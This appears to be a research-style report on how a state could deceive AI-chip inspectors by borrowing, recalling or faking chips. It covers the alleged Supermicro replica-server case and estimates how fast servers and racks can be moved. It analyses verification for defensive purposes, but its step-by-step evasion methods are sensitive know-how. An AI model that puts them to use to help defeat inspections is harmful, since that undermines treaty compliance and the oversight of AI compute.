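# Moving AI chips between data centers to deceive inspectors

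## How can the same chips be counted at more than one data center?

An international agreement on AI might cap the number of AI chips a state may hold, or require it to report where each chip is. To check such a report, inspectors would visit data centers and look for the chips on the state's list. A state that had secretly sent some of its chips elsewhere could fill the gaps at each site by moving in chips from another before the inspectors arrived. If that worked, the inspectors would count the same chips at two or more sites and wrongly conclude that none were missing.

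An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centers, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Manufacturers mount accelerators in servers, which are complete computers in a metal case. A common server design holds eight H100s. Technicians slide the servers into racks, which are tall steel frames with power and network connections. Some newer systems are sold as whole racks, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 accelerators so closely that they can work as a single machine.

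Treaty designers are interested in chips because they are scarce and physical. Only a handful of companies design and make the specialized chips that advanced AI depends on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking these chips from the factory onward over searching for secret data centers, since AI chips look much like other computer equipment from a distance and a state could hide them among ordinary machines. Counting chips depends on each one being in only one place at a time, unlike a model, which can be copied.

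Inspectors would count chips to enforce limits like those in the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and any cluster outside a monitored facility with more computing power than 16 H100s. Three servers with eight H100s each in one unmonitored building would break the second rule. International inspection of AI chips remains a proposal, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet.

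### Inspection by random sample

Scher and Thiergart describe a "low-tech" scheme that needs no new hardware. Governments report the data centers that house their AI chips, identify and count the chips in each, and keep an up-to-date register of this information. Inspectors then visit the reported sites and confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is present. Scher and Thiergart consider this technically feasible today and think the hard part is political, because governments must let foreign inspectors into the data centers.

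In a scheme of this kind, inspectors pick sites at random from the register, then pick chips at random at each site. This saves labor without letting the state know in advance which chips will be examined. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, estimates that with ten million chips in the world, about 232,000 examinations a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end. That is a little over 2 percent of the stock. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, the job would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, had in 2021.

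In Shavit's plan, inspectors first check the chip's serial number. A match confirms that this is the chip they asked for and that the owner has not secretly resold it. They then read a log of the chip's past activity, which is the main purpose of the visit, and look for signs of tampering.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) adopts the check that chips are present and calls it "diversion detection inspections". Inspectors choose a random sample of the chip identifiers listed at a facility, the operator gives them access to those chips, and they check that each one is there. Baker describes these inspections to show that methods with a track record in nuclear arms control could work, and explicitly says that they are not a policy suggestion.

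Baker also noted that a dishonest operator could claim that the chips inspectors asked to see had just been shipped. The excuse is plausible because data centers do sell, repair and replace hardware. Baker suggests requiring each site to keep the chips it receives for a minimum period before sending them on, so that inspectors always have access to enough of the stock. This rule does less to address chips that are moved without any record of the transfer.

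That second kind of movement can undermine sampling, which assumes that the stock stays in place between when the state learns which site the inspectors have chosen and when they check it. You can infer the whole from a random sample only if nobody can rearrange the stock after learning what will be sampled. A shopkeeper who knows which shelf the auditor will count, and has an hour to restock it from the other shelves, can pass every audit with a half-empty shop. This is informally called a shell game, after the street swindle in which a pea seems to be under one cup but is under another.

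Scher and Thiergart say that routine inspections might not be frequent enough to detect chips being moved and used, and suggest that reported data centers may then need continuous monitoring, with cameras on the chips and controls at the perimeter. If a site expects one visit a year, its chips can spend most of the year somewhere else. A state that always gets enough warning to bring the chips back can also pass monthly inspections, though it has to move the chips twelve times as often. Baker addresses this problem more directly by advising that inspections should often be short-notice and randomly timed.

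### Borrowing, recall and substitution

Published proposals mostly discuss this kind of movement in passing. The way the inspections work suggests three forms of the deception, which require different things of the state and evade different checks.

**Borrowing** means replacing the missing chips with chips from another declared site, that is, a site the state has reported. The state needs transport and a declared site that inspectors are not visiting. It does not need a secret facility nearby, and the missing chips can keep working wherever they are, even abroad. The borrowed chips are real and working, so they satisfy inspectors who count chips or switch machines on. Inspectors can detect the substitution by comparing the chips' identifiers with the register, unless the state has also forged the identifiers.

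That comparison exposes borrowed chips, however, only if the register ties each identifier to one site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a similar check for US export controls, in which inspectors read serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with official records. The paper notes that the records the United States already holds show cumulative shipments, not what is at each site now. A chip borrowed from another of the same company's data centers might therefore pass the check.

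Borrowing can also happen inside a single building. An operator with too few chips could move servers from a hall that inspectors have finished checking into one they have not yet entered, to be counted again. Baker considers the opposite case, in which an operator hides surplus chips by moving them during an inspection into areas that the inspectors will not check again. Baker proposes that inspectors watch the exits of rooms and search what leaves, which would also stop this kind of borrowing.

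**Recall** means bringing the missing chips back for the inspection from a covert site, one the state never reported, and removing them again afterward. This form has the most demanding geographic requirement, since the covert site must be close enough for the chips to arrive and be back in their racks before the inspectors look. It is also the hardest to detect during the inspection. Because these are the listed chips, inspectors find the right number of working chips with the right identifiers, which gives the false impression that the chips have been there all along.

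The activity log in Shavit's plan could still reveal that a chip had been recalled, since the chip would bring back traces of what it had been doing. This would work only if chips kept such logs and the owner could not tamper with them unnoticed. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's built-in protections, and relies on the inspector to find the damage. Without logs, an inspection shows only what is at the data center at that moment, which the owner can change beforehand by recalling chips.

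**Substitution** means showing something else in place of the missing chips: empty cases, dead hardware, or cheaper working hardware under false labels. The state doesn't have to move anything on the day of the inspection, and the real chips can be anywhere in the world. It needs forged labels and convincing stand-ins, which it can prepare months ahead. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The indictment alleges a scheme that used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment already smuggled to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering. Checking that it works would expose a dead replica, but a weaker working chip under a false label would pass a simple test, so inspectors would also have to establish what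 kind of chip it was.

| | Borrowing | Recall | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware on show | Real chips listed at another declared site | The missing chips themselves | Replicas, or other hardware under false labels |
| What the state needs | Transport, and a site that inspectors are not visiting | Transport, and a covert site within reach | False labels and stand-ins, prepared in advance |
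| A bare count | Deceived | Deceived | Deceived |
| A check of identifiers against a site-by-site register | Catches it, unless the identifiers are forged | Deceived | Deceived if inspectors read only the labels |
| A test that the hardware works | Deceived | Deceived | Catches dead replicas, may miss weaker chips |

A state could combine these methods. For example, borrowed chips with forged labels would pass a count, a label check and a test of whether the chips work.

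### An example with ten sites

Suppose a state has ten declared sites and lists 10,000 chips at each, 100,000 in all. Only 90,000 are there, because the state has taken 1,000 from each site and is secretly using those 10,000 elsewhere.

This is a serious violation. If the chips are H100s, they are worth about $310 million, based on Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. Running together at their theoretical top speed, they would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in a little over a day. At a third of that speed, which is more realistic for training, they would need three and a half days.

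Now suppose the inspectors announce a visit to one site, where they plan only to count the chips. Before they arrive, the state trucks in 1,000 chips from a site that nobody is visiting. That is 125 eight-chip servers, or 14 racks if each rack holds 72 chips. The inspectors count 10,000 chips and find nothing wrong. The lending site is down to 8,000, so a second team arriving there during the loan would find a gap twice as large as before. This is why inspectors would visit several sites at the same time.

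The state does not have to return the borrowed chips. It can leave the lending site short until inspectors choose to visit it, then fill the gap with chips from elsewhere. Once the inspectors have visited all ten sites, one after another, they will have counted 100,000 chips, although the country's declared sites hold only 90,000.

If inspectors carry the register and, once inside, ask for 100 chips by identification number, about ten of those numbers will belong to chips that are not there. Borrowing chips from another site no longer helps the state, because those chips carry that site's numbers. Recalling chips from the covert site still works, and the state needs to bring back only the 1,000 that belong to the chosen site, leaving the other 9,000 running.

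Inspectors should choose which chips to check after they arrive. If they send the list of 100 serial numbers when they announce the visit, the state has to bring back only the ten or so that are missing, which might fit in one van. The same problem limits a cheaper method that Avellar and Grunewald propose, in which the owner must ship chips chosen by serial number to a nearby American embassy or similar office within, say, 24 to 48 hours. They intend the deadline to show that a chip was already in the country, and it may do that well, but it cannot show which building the chip came from. Shavit's option of bringing sampled chips to a neutral inspection site has the same weakness, although it spares the owner from having inspectors in the data center.

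The state can also choose how to distribute the missing chips among its ten sites. If it empties one site and leaves the other nine full, nine out of ten random visits will require no deception, but a visit to the empty site will require moving in 10,000 chips, or 1,250 servers, at short notice. Spreading the shortage evenly would require a move for every visit, but of only 1,000 chips each time. Which is safer for the state depends on how many chips it can move in the time it has.

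### Why a state might take the risk

If the state leaves the gaps open in the example, the first full count at any site will find 1,000 chips missing. The state also cannot easily remove the missing chips from the records. Shavit's register would track custody of each chip from the factory onward and hold the latest holder responsible if it disappeared. Baker would have inspectors watch the destruction of retired chips, so that nobody could report a chip as destroyed and keep it. An owner would therefore have to be able to show inspectors any registered chip for years, and moving chips between sites is one way to do so.

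Instead of moving chips, a state could refuse inspectors entry or stall them. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that refusing to cooperate could itself count as evidence of a violation, as it does in nuclear inspections. A state can avoid this by letting inspectors in and showing them full racks.

However, many people must know about the move. Someone has to disconnect the servers, load them, drive them to the other site and install them again. Guards at both gates see the trucks, and network staff at the lending site see machines go offline. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs, interviews with personnel and the work of national intelligence agencies as three of their six layers of verification, and say that the value of whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A covert data center can run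 with a small and carefully chosen staff, but borrowing and recall involve ordinary workers at declared sites every time inspectors visit, and inspectors can interview those workers. Substitution is easier to keep secret because a small team can prepare the stand-ins once.

Moving chips also leaves records. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the operator hand over rack maps and shipping and receiving logs before an inspection. To hide a loan of 1,000 chips, the state would have to falsify these records at both sites and keep them consistent. A capable state might manage this, since Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list doctored logs among the ways to evade a data-center inspection. They also think commercial satellites could detect computing equipment being moved, though a covered loading dock would presumably make that difficult.

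A state with a small shortage would also have to weigh the risk of being caught moving chips. An operator can explain a few missing chips as a clerical error or a theft, and Avellar and Grunewald's inspection reports leave room for explanations and corrective action. But the operator could not explain away a convoy of servers that leaves an hour after the inspectors announce where they are going. Admitting the discrepancy is therefore probably the safer choice for a state missing 20 chips, but not for one missing 10,000. The price of trucks and overtime would hardly matter to the kind of adversary Scher and Thiergart have in mind, a government prepared to spend billions of dollars on defeating verification.

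## Has anyone deceived inspectors by moving or faking equipment?

The best-documented case involving AI chips led to the 2026 US indictment of three men linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). Prosecutors allege that the men substituted equipment to make a profit. No state is publicly known to have moved working AI chips between declared sites to deceive inspectors.

### The Supermicro case

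Prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on March 19, 2026. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor and broker. Prosecutors did not name the company, but Supermicro confirmed its links to all three men in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Sun has since pleaded guilty, but Liaw denies the charges, so the account below is still a set of allegations.

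The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes how servers allegedly reached China. Liaw and Chang got a Southeast Asian company, identified publicly only as Company-1, to order the servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, although US rules bar selling the servers' chips there without a license.

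Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of them allegedly went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. If a server with eight H100s costs $250,000, which matches the chip price in the ten-site example, $2.5 billion would buy 10,000 servers holding 80,000 chips, or eight times the shortage in that example. The true number is probably lower because some of the servers held newer, more expensive chips.

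The number of servers that reached China is less clear. In the Justice Department's release, an FBI official mentions "hundreds of servers". The same official refers to "significant quantities" in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Hundreds of servers could account for the April and May shipments if each cost more than half a million dollars, but not for all $2.5 billion, since even 1,000 servers would have to cost $2.5 million each.

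### How the group allegedly got through two inspections

Supermicro's own compliance team made the first check, putting shipments on hold and beginning audits as Company-1's orders grew. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1's executives to manage access, and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

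The group allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas for an audit in August 2025, and staged thousands of them over the course of the scheme. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* reports an allegation that one auditor never looked at the replicas in person, and that Sun instead sent photos and videos while Company-1 paid for the auditor's entertainment elsewhere. If so, the check depended on images chosen by the people under inspection, and better replicas would have made no difference.

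The false leases were a riskier lie, because an auditor could have checked them against physical facts. If Company-1 had been running 10,000 servers at 10 kilowatts each, roughly the maximum for an eight-chip H100 server, it would have needed about 100 megawatts. That is enough for a large data center, and such a supply is much harder to fake than a lease. But Company-1 claimed to be storing the servers, and boxed hardware uses no power and does no work that an inspector could measure. Inspectors would face the same difficulty under a treaty that lets states keep chips in storage, and would have to open boxes and switch on a sample.

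The US Commerce Department conducted the second check in December 2025, to verify that the exported servers were at the locations listed in the paperwork. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the replicas from the August audit, transferred labels and serial-number stickers to them and their boxes, and repacked them. Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

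Reusing the replicas makes this case more like the shell game. A blank replica can stand in for any server of the same model, so with new labels one stock of fakes can cover different missing servers at successive inspections. Prosecutors have not publicly explained why the labels had to change, but the likely reason is that Commerce was asking about particular purchases and the replicas had to match them. An inspector who compared only the serial numbers from August and December might have concluded that they belonged to two different sets of servers. Marks left on the equipment by the first auditors would have been more likely to expose the reuse, if the two teams shared their records.

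### How much warning did they have?

The public accounts do not specify how much notice preceded either inspection. Sun and the broker evidently knew about the December visit early enough to prepare for it. They already had the replicas, which were the most time-consuming item and were at least four months old, so they mainly had to change labels and repack boxes.

If each server takes roughly ten minutes, two people working eight hours a day can finish 96 a day, so 1,000 servers would take them ten or eleven days. Twenty people could finish in little more than one day. Short notice of an inspection would therefore have limited two smugglers who wanted to keep the secret between themselves, but a government could assign more people. Short notice also wouldn't help against replicas that already had the right labels.

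Inspecting sooner after delivery might have helped more in this case, because the real servers might still have been in Company-1's possession. The August audit came about three months after the large April and May shipments, and the Commerce visit came about seven months after them. By then the real servers were allegedly in China with customers who had paid for them. Even an early visit, though, could not have shown that the servers would still be there a week later.

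### What exposed the scheme

Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the broker preparing the replicas, and the U.S. Department of Justice published stills from the footage. Prosecutors also describe encrypted messages in which the group discussed server quantities, destinations in China and ways to hide the scheme from U.S. authorities, so prosecutors must have obtained the messages or a witness who knew their contents.

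It is not public what first alerted investigators, who owned the cameras, when investigators obtained the footage, or whether the Commerce officer recognized the replicas. Prosecutors filed the indictment about three months after the visit. The officer may have recognized the replicas, or an investigation may already have been under way. The case therefore doesn't prove that on-site inspection catches replicas or that it misses them.

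However, most of the published evidence comes from the preparations and the people involved, not from examining the servers. This supports the argument that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence should back up inspections. A government would also be harder to catch than a smuggling ring, because it can keep this kind of evidence from investigators. It can switch off the cameras in its own warehouse or withhold the recordings, and its police will not help foreign investigators seize phones.

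### Where the prosecution stands

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports four counts: three for conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and one concerning obstruction of justice. His plea is part of a deal with prosecutors, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The court is due to sentence him on September 8, 2027. The details of any cooperation remain undisclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. If he testifies, the public may learn how much warning the group had and how closely the inspectors looked.

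Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. The judge first set the trial for November 2, 2026, according to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*. It has reportedly moved to March 2027, but the only source for the new date is a secondary report, Patel's (2026) *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Sun's guilty plea does not settle the case against Liaw, who can still contest the facts at trial.

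Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, has told investors that the company was a victim (Fortune, 2026). In August the company said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Nvidia, which made the chips, said that it gives diverted systems no service or support and that enforcement is "rigorous and effective" (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). The claim about enforcement is hard to reconcile with the allegation that hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers left for China within a few weeks.

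### Why smugglers would choose replicas and a state might not

Company-1 had little choice but to use replicas. To recall the real servers, it would have had to persuade customers in China to disconnect machines they had bought and send them back for each inspection. It could have borrowed similar servers only if thousands were available for a few days, and prosecutors don't describe any such supply.

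The Supermicro case gives little idea of how well borrowing or recall would work for a state with ten well-stocked data centers. Such a state could borrow working chips from its other sites, order operators to cooperate, close roads and use its own drivers. Ordinary smuggling cases give little idea either, because getting chips across a border is a different task from showing them to inspectors on demand. In one such case, US prosecutors brought charges in early October 2026 against a California man accused of sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

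The lack of a known case is also only weak evidence that states would not try. No international inspectorate counts AI chips yet, so no state has had a reason to move them between declared sites for a count. Even if inspections were in place, a successful deception would stay out of the public record. Whether borrowing and recall are practical depends on whether a state can disconnect working servers, transport them and get them running again before the inspectors arrive, which the Supermicro defendants never had to attempt.

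## How quickly can AI servers and racks be moved?

A well-prepared state could probably move 1,000 chips in air-cooled servers across a city and switch them on within 6 to 34 hours. Getting the chips to work together as one machine would take days or weeks. These estimates are based on manufacturers' manuals and on accounts of two organizations that moved racks of ordinary servers in a hurry, because nobody appears to have published a timed trial of such a move.

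### What the inspectors ask to see

How long a move takes depends heavily on what state the hardware must be in when inspectors see it. If they only count chips or read serial numbers, the servers just have to be in the room, and could be on pallets or in uncabled racks.

If the inspectors want the hardware powered on, the servers also need electricity and cooling. Nvidia's DGX B200, an eight-chip server, has six power supplies, but Nvidia says it will start with three. A crew in a hurry could therefore plug in only three cords per server and connect the high-speed network later, because each server can start up and list its chips without it.

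The most demanding test is to run one computation across many servers in a cluster. To pass it after a move, staff have to reconnect the high-speed network, match the software on every machine and find faulty cables. A state that can pass a chip count the same evening might need another week or more to pass this test.

### The stages of a move

At the lending site, staff shut the machines down, disconnect the power, network and any cooling pipes, remove the hardware and load it onto trucks. At the receiving site, other staff unload it, install it, reconnect it and start it up. Each server has to go through these stages in order, but different servers can be at different stages at the same time. For example, one truck can be on the road while crews are still removing the next load.

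In the ten-site example, lending 1,000 chips means moving 125 eight-chip servers. Suppose 20 two-person crews work at each end, and each crew needs 30 minutes to shut down and remove a server and 45 minutes to install and reconnect one. Suppose also that loading, unloading and starting up take half an hour each, and the drive takes an hour. If each stage starts only when the previous one has finished, the move takes a little over 11 hours. If trucks leave as they fill, it takes a little over eight.

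Fitting is the longest step, taking more than five of the eight hours. Doubling the crews at both ends cuts the total to six hours. Beyond that, extra people help less and less, because loading, driving and unloading the first truck still takes two hours. In practice, a shortage of lifts or loading docks could slow the move before the state ran out of workers.

A state can also do much of the work before it knows which site the inspectors will choose, such as labeling cables, rehearsing the crews and keeping trucks waiting. But if it shuts down the lending site's machines in advance, it loses the computing they would have done.

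### Single modules

The smallest thing worth moving is a single accelerator. In eight-chip servers, each accelerator is a module that sits in a socket under its own heatsink. Under Dell's instructions for installing an H100, a technician aligns the module with the socket, tightens four screws in a set order and replaces the covers. Two people then carry the tray of modules back to the server and slide it in.

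Some servers need heavier equipment. Lenovo requires two people and a lift that can bear 181 kilograms to remove the board that holds all eight accelerators in one of its machines. Neither company says how long the job takes.

GPU modules are easy to carry. According to Lenovo, the whole GPU section of an eight-chip H100 server weighs about 73 kilograms, so one module with its heatsink must weigh less than about 9 kilograms. A van that can carry a tonne could take more than 100 of them, which would suit a state that wants to avoid a convoy of heavy trucks.

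To move 1,000 loose modules, crews would have to open 125 servers at each end, and the receiving site would need servers with empty sockets of the right type. If two people need an hour to empty a server and an hour and a half to fill one, moving loose modules takes longer than moving whole servers. Moving loose modules makes most sense when the state originally removed only the modules and left the servers in their racks.

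### Air-cooled eight-chip servers

Nvidia's DGX H100 weighs 130 kilograms according to its manual, and 170 kilograms in its shipping package according to its datasheet. The newer DGX B200 weighs 142 kilograms. Two people can't safely lift either into a rack, so each crew needs a mechanical lift. Lenovo's comparable server weighs about 103 kilograms, and technicians can take it apart and carry it in sections.

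These air-cooled servers are relatively quick to disconnect because there is no liquid to drain. The DGX B200 has six locking power cords, four ports for the cluster network, and a handful of other ports for storage and management, or about 15 cables if every standard port is in use. Nvidia offers to help customers move the system but gives no timetable.

The 125 servers for the loan would weigh about 16 tonnes bare, or 21 tonnes in their packaging. One or two heavy trucks could carry them. Packing and unpacking would take time, so a state might skip the packaging for a short trip on good roads and accept a few broken machines.

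### Liquid-cooled racks

Nvidia's 72-chip systems are much harder to move. Lenovo's version of the GB300 NVL72 holds the chips in 18 trays, four to a tray, and the switches that connect them in nine more. Each chip tray weighs 29 kilograms and each switch tray weighs 17. The trays and the empty cabinet, which is almost 2.3 meters high, together weigh 860 kilograms, not counting power supplies, pipes and cables. The equipment vendor RDP puts the finished rack at 1.36 tonnes. The installation firm Introl, in *GB200 NVL72 Deployment*, puts the previous model at 1.5 tonnes.

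Many floors can't support the weight of an AI rack. Introl calculates that a rack exerts a load of 1,875 kilograms per square meter, while a standard raised floor supports 1,000, and says that such floors need steel plates to spread the weight. Introl also counts more than 5,000 connections in a rack. Most are presumably internal and can stay in place if the rack moves as one piece, but crews would still have to reconnect the network cables, power feeds and coolant pipes.

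Dealing with the coolant adds more work. Lenovo ships these racks with pressurized nitrogen in the cooling system instead of liquid. A switched-off rack can withstand temperatures down to −40°C when filled with nitrogen, but only down to 10°C with the usual glycol coolant inside. On a warm day, a state in a hurry might leave the coolant in and risk a leak. In winter, it would need heated trucks or time to drain the racks.

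Crews could also move the trays and leave the cabinets behind. In Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray*, the technician slides the tray out onto a lift, caps its connectors and blows out the coolant with compressed air for about five minutes. The technician then fills the tray with nitrogen, packs it in a carton and straps it to a pallet, which holds at most four trays. The 250 trays that hold 1,000 chips would fill 63 pallets.

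Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack* describes how to install a tray once it arrives. The technician releases the nitrogen, pumps in coolant until no more air bubbles come out, fits the rails, slides the tray in and reconnects the cables. Lenovo designed the pipe connections so that technicians can remove a tray without draining the rest of the rack, which speeds up the work.

Lenovo warns against leaving several trays open at once, because the rack may tip over. This limits how many people can work on a rack at the same time. If removing and packing a tray takes half an hour, emptying one rack takes nine hours. Rolling the whole rack away would probably be quicker. Either way, the state needs trained technicians at both sites. Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* also list a pump, an air compressor, a nitrogen cylinder and a lift among the tools, and the state would need several sets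 to work on many racks at once.

### A planned move across the San Francisco Bay Area

The most complete public log of a data-center move comes from Shadowserver, a nonprofit that collects data on internet security threats. It had to leave its data center in San Jose in August 2020 and moved to Oakland, about 65 kilometers away. Shadowserver's *The Data Center Move* (2020) describes almost 120,000 pounds (54 tonnes) of equipment, including 50 racks that had to run at the new site. Each loaded rack weighed 680 to 860 kilograms.

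Early on August 14, staff unbolted the racks and began shutting everything down. They lost time on bolts stripped by the original installers. The next day, more than 20 movers with six trucks made 16 trips, and Shadowserver expected at most six more the day after. The old room was empty on August 17. The new site was online by the end of August 18, and on August 19 every rack was in place and had power.

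The trucks were on the road for only a small part of those six days. Each truck could carry only a few racks because of weight limits and a $2 million insurance limit per truck. At the H100 price used in the ten-site example, a single 72-chip rack would exceed that insurance limit, but a state deceiving inspectors would be unlikely to let insurance delay the move. At the end, Shadowserver was waiting for a network company to make one connection, which takes about a minute, because the company's technician couldn't get into the building the day before.

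Shadowserver also had months to prepare. Contractors installed the power supply, cable trays and fencing before the racks arrived, and staff labeled every rack so that the movers would take them in the right order. Shadowserver had rejected several buildings over their loading docks, because it thought lifting loaded racks off a truck with a forklift was too dangerous. Even so, it expected to spend at least another week adjusting the cooling.

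Inspectors could have counted most of the racks in Oakland on the second or third day. If they had insisted on seeing the racks running, a state in Shadowserver's position would have needed five or six days.

### A hasty move from Sacramento to Portland

Twitter, now called X, moved its servers faster and much less carefully. In December 2022 its new owner, Elon Musk, wanted to close a data center in Sacramento and send the servers to Portland, about 930 kilometers away. Walter Isaacson describes the move in his biography of Musk, and Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day Elon Musk Decided To Personally* quotes his account at length.

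A manager told Musk that the company would need at least six to nine months to leave safely. Musk instead flew to Sacramento, crawled under the floor and unplugged a rack himself. According to Isaacson, the racks weighed about 2,500 pounds (1.1 tonnes) each, and an employee had warned that contractors would have to lift the floor panels and disconnect cables and earthquake supports. Musk's team wheeled the racks out without crates and secured them in the truck with straps from a shop. They had loaded four racks by three o'clock on the first day of loading, and the building's operator ordered them to stop.

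After a short pause, the team hired cheap movers, used every truck available in Sacramento and moved more than 700 racks in three days, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk spent Christmas Eve moving servers* (2023). That is about 230 racks a day. Spreading all the company's racks over the six to nine months the manager wanted would have meant moving 20 to 30 a day. X's own staff dealt with the remaining racks in January.

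Futurism gives the figure as 700 "servers", which would have filled only about 25 racks if they were individual computers. But Isaacson uses "server" for a whole rack, as when he describes rolling a 2,000-pound server across the floor, so the figure is probably 700 racks in both reports. That many racks would weigh about 790 tonnes, or some 40 heavy truckloads, which fits the claim that the team used up the local supply of trucks.

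Other sources support the size and date of the move, but only Isaacson reports the rate of 700 racks in three days. X said that leaving Sacramento involved 5,200 racks and 148,000 servers and freed 48 megawatts of capacity, according to both Data Center Dynamics and Oladimeji's *X claims $100m annual savings upon exiting Sacramento data center* (2023). That is about 28 servers per rack, close to Isaacson's 30. SiliconANGLE's *Twitter reportedly closes Sacramento data center as part of cost-cutting initiative*, published on December 30, 2022, cites the *New York Times* and dates the disconnection to the previous week, which matches the biography.

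If the rate is right, a state that has emptied a declared site of 10,000 chips could refill it with servers within a day or two of the order, plus travel time. That would take 1,250 eight-chip servers with a combined weight of about 163 tonnes, roughly a fifth of what Musk's team reportedly moved in three days.

After a move, the servers also have to be made to work again. One of Musk's cousins said that all the servers reached Portland safely, but nobody reported when they were running again. The manager had warned that Portland's rooms needed upgrading because they had different rack and power densities. Twitter had a long outage within days. Musk later called the shutdown a mistake, partly because the company's software contained 70,000 references to Sacramento. If a state borrowed chips from a busy data center, that data center's users could face similar failures.

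### How fast companies install new AI clusters

New AI clusters give a better idea of how fast crews can install accelerators. xAI built its Colossus cluster in Memphis, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. That figure comes from Kennedy's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, an account of a tour that Supermicro sponsored. Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Nvidia's announcement, which TechPowerUp reproduced, but Nvidia didn't say how many of the chips were running by then.

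xAI then doubled the cluster to around 200,000 chips in roughly 92 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. On average that is almost 1,100 chips a day, or the whole loan in the ten-site example every day for three months. The crews had a building full of new equipment and a company willing to spend billions of dollars on speed. A government could match that for a single day at one site.

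Most projects go more slowly. Nvidia (2023) advertises that its H100 clusters can be deployed "in weeks". RDP's plan for a site with 72-chip racks takes 16 weeks. Three of those are for anchoring the cabinets, filling them with coolant and checking for leaks, and seven are for the network and software. The Information reported that Meta replaced racks of ordinary processors with racks of GPUs in five data centers in what Meta called "a matter of months".

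These times are only a rough guide to how long a deception would take. New racks arrive in protective packaging, already tested at the factory, and don't need to be shut down first. But installers usually have to lay cables and pipes in a room that has never held such machines, and often have to wait for deliveries or electricity.

Staff must disconnect used servers before moving them, and the original packaging may be gone. But the servers have already run for months, so fewer should fail than new ones when staff switch them on. The biggest advantage is that, if the missing chips once worked at the inspected site, their power feeds, coolant pipes and network cables may still be in place, and crews could plug the replacements into them. That could make this kind of move quicker than an ordinary relocation or a new installation.

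### Space, power and cooling at the receiving site

The gap may not be ready to use, though. The state might have given the gap's electricity to other machines, or listed chips at a site that never had the capacity to run them. Placing 1,000 chips in a room takes only floor space and a strong enough floor, but running them also takes power. At full load, 125 DGX B200 servers would draw about 1.8 megawatts, and 14 racks of Lenovo's 72-chip system would draw about 1.9.

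Older rooms are unlikely to have that much to spare. Shadowserver planned for 6.5 kilowatts per rack, less than half of what one DGX B200 can draw. X's figures imply about 9 kilowatts per rack in Sacramento. A 72-chip rack would need 135 kilowatts, as much as 15 of X's racks, and at least 59 liters of coolant a minute.

A shortage of power would expose the state only if the inspectors asked to see most of the chips running at once. If the inspectors switch on 100 chips in one hall and then move to the next, the state needs only enough power for 100 chips. Servers that are on but idle also draw much less than their maximum power.

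### Estimated relocation times

The table below gives low and high estimates of how long it takes to move 1,000 chips after the order is given, based on the handling times above. It assumes that a short drive takes one hour and a day's drive takes ten. For modules and servers, each end has 40 two-person crews in the low estimates. In the high estimates, each end has five crews that work around the clock and finish each stage before starting the next.

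For 72-chip racks, the low figures assume one crew per rack, with two hours to disconnect it, an hour each to load and unload it, four hours to install it and an hour to start it up. The high figures allow two days to shut down and move the racks, in line with Shadowserver's pace, and five more days for anchoring, coolant and leak tests.

Moving servers or racks by air takes an estimated 8 to 24 hours from door to door. The low estimate is for a flight with an aircraft already waiting. Full racks would need a cargo aircraft because they are too tall to stand upright in the hold of a passenger plane.

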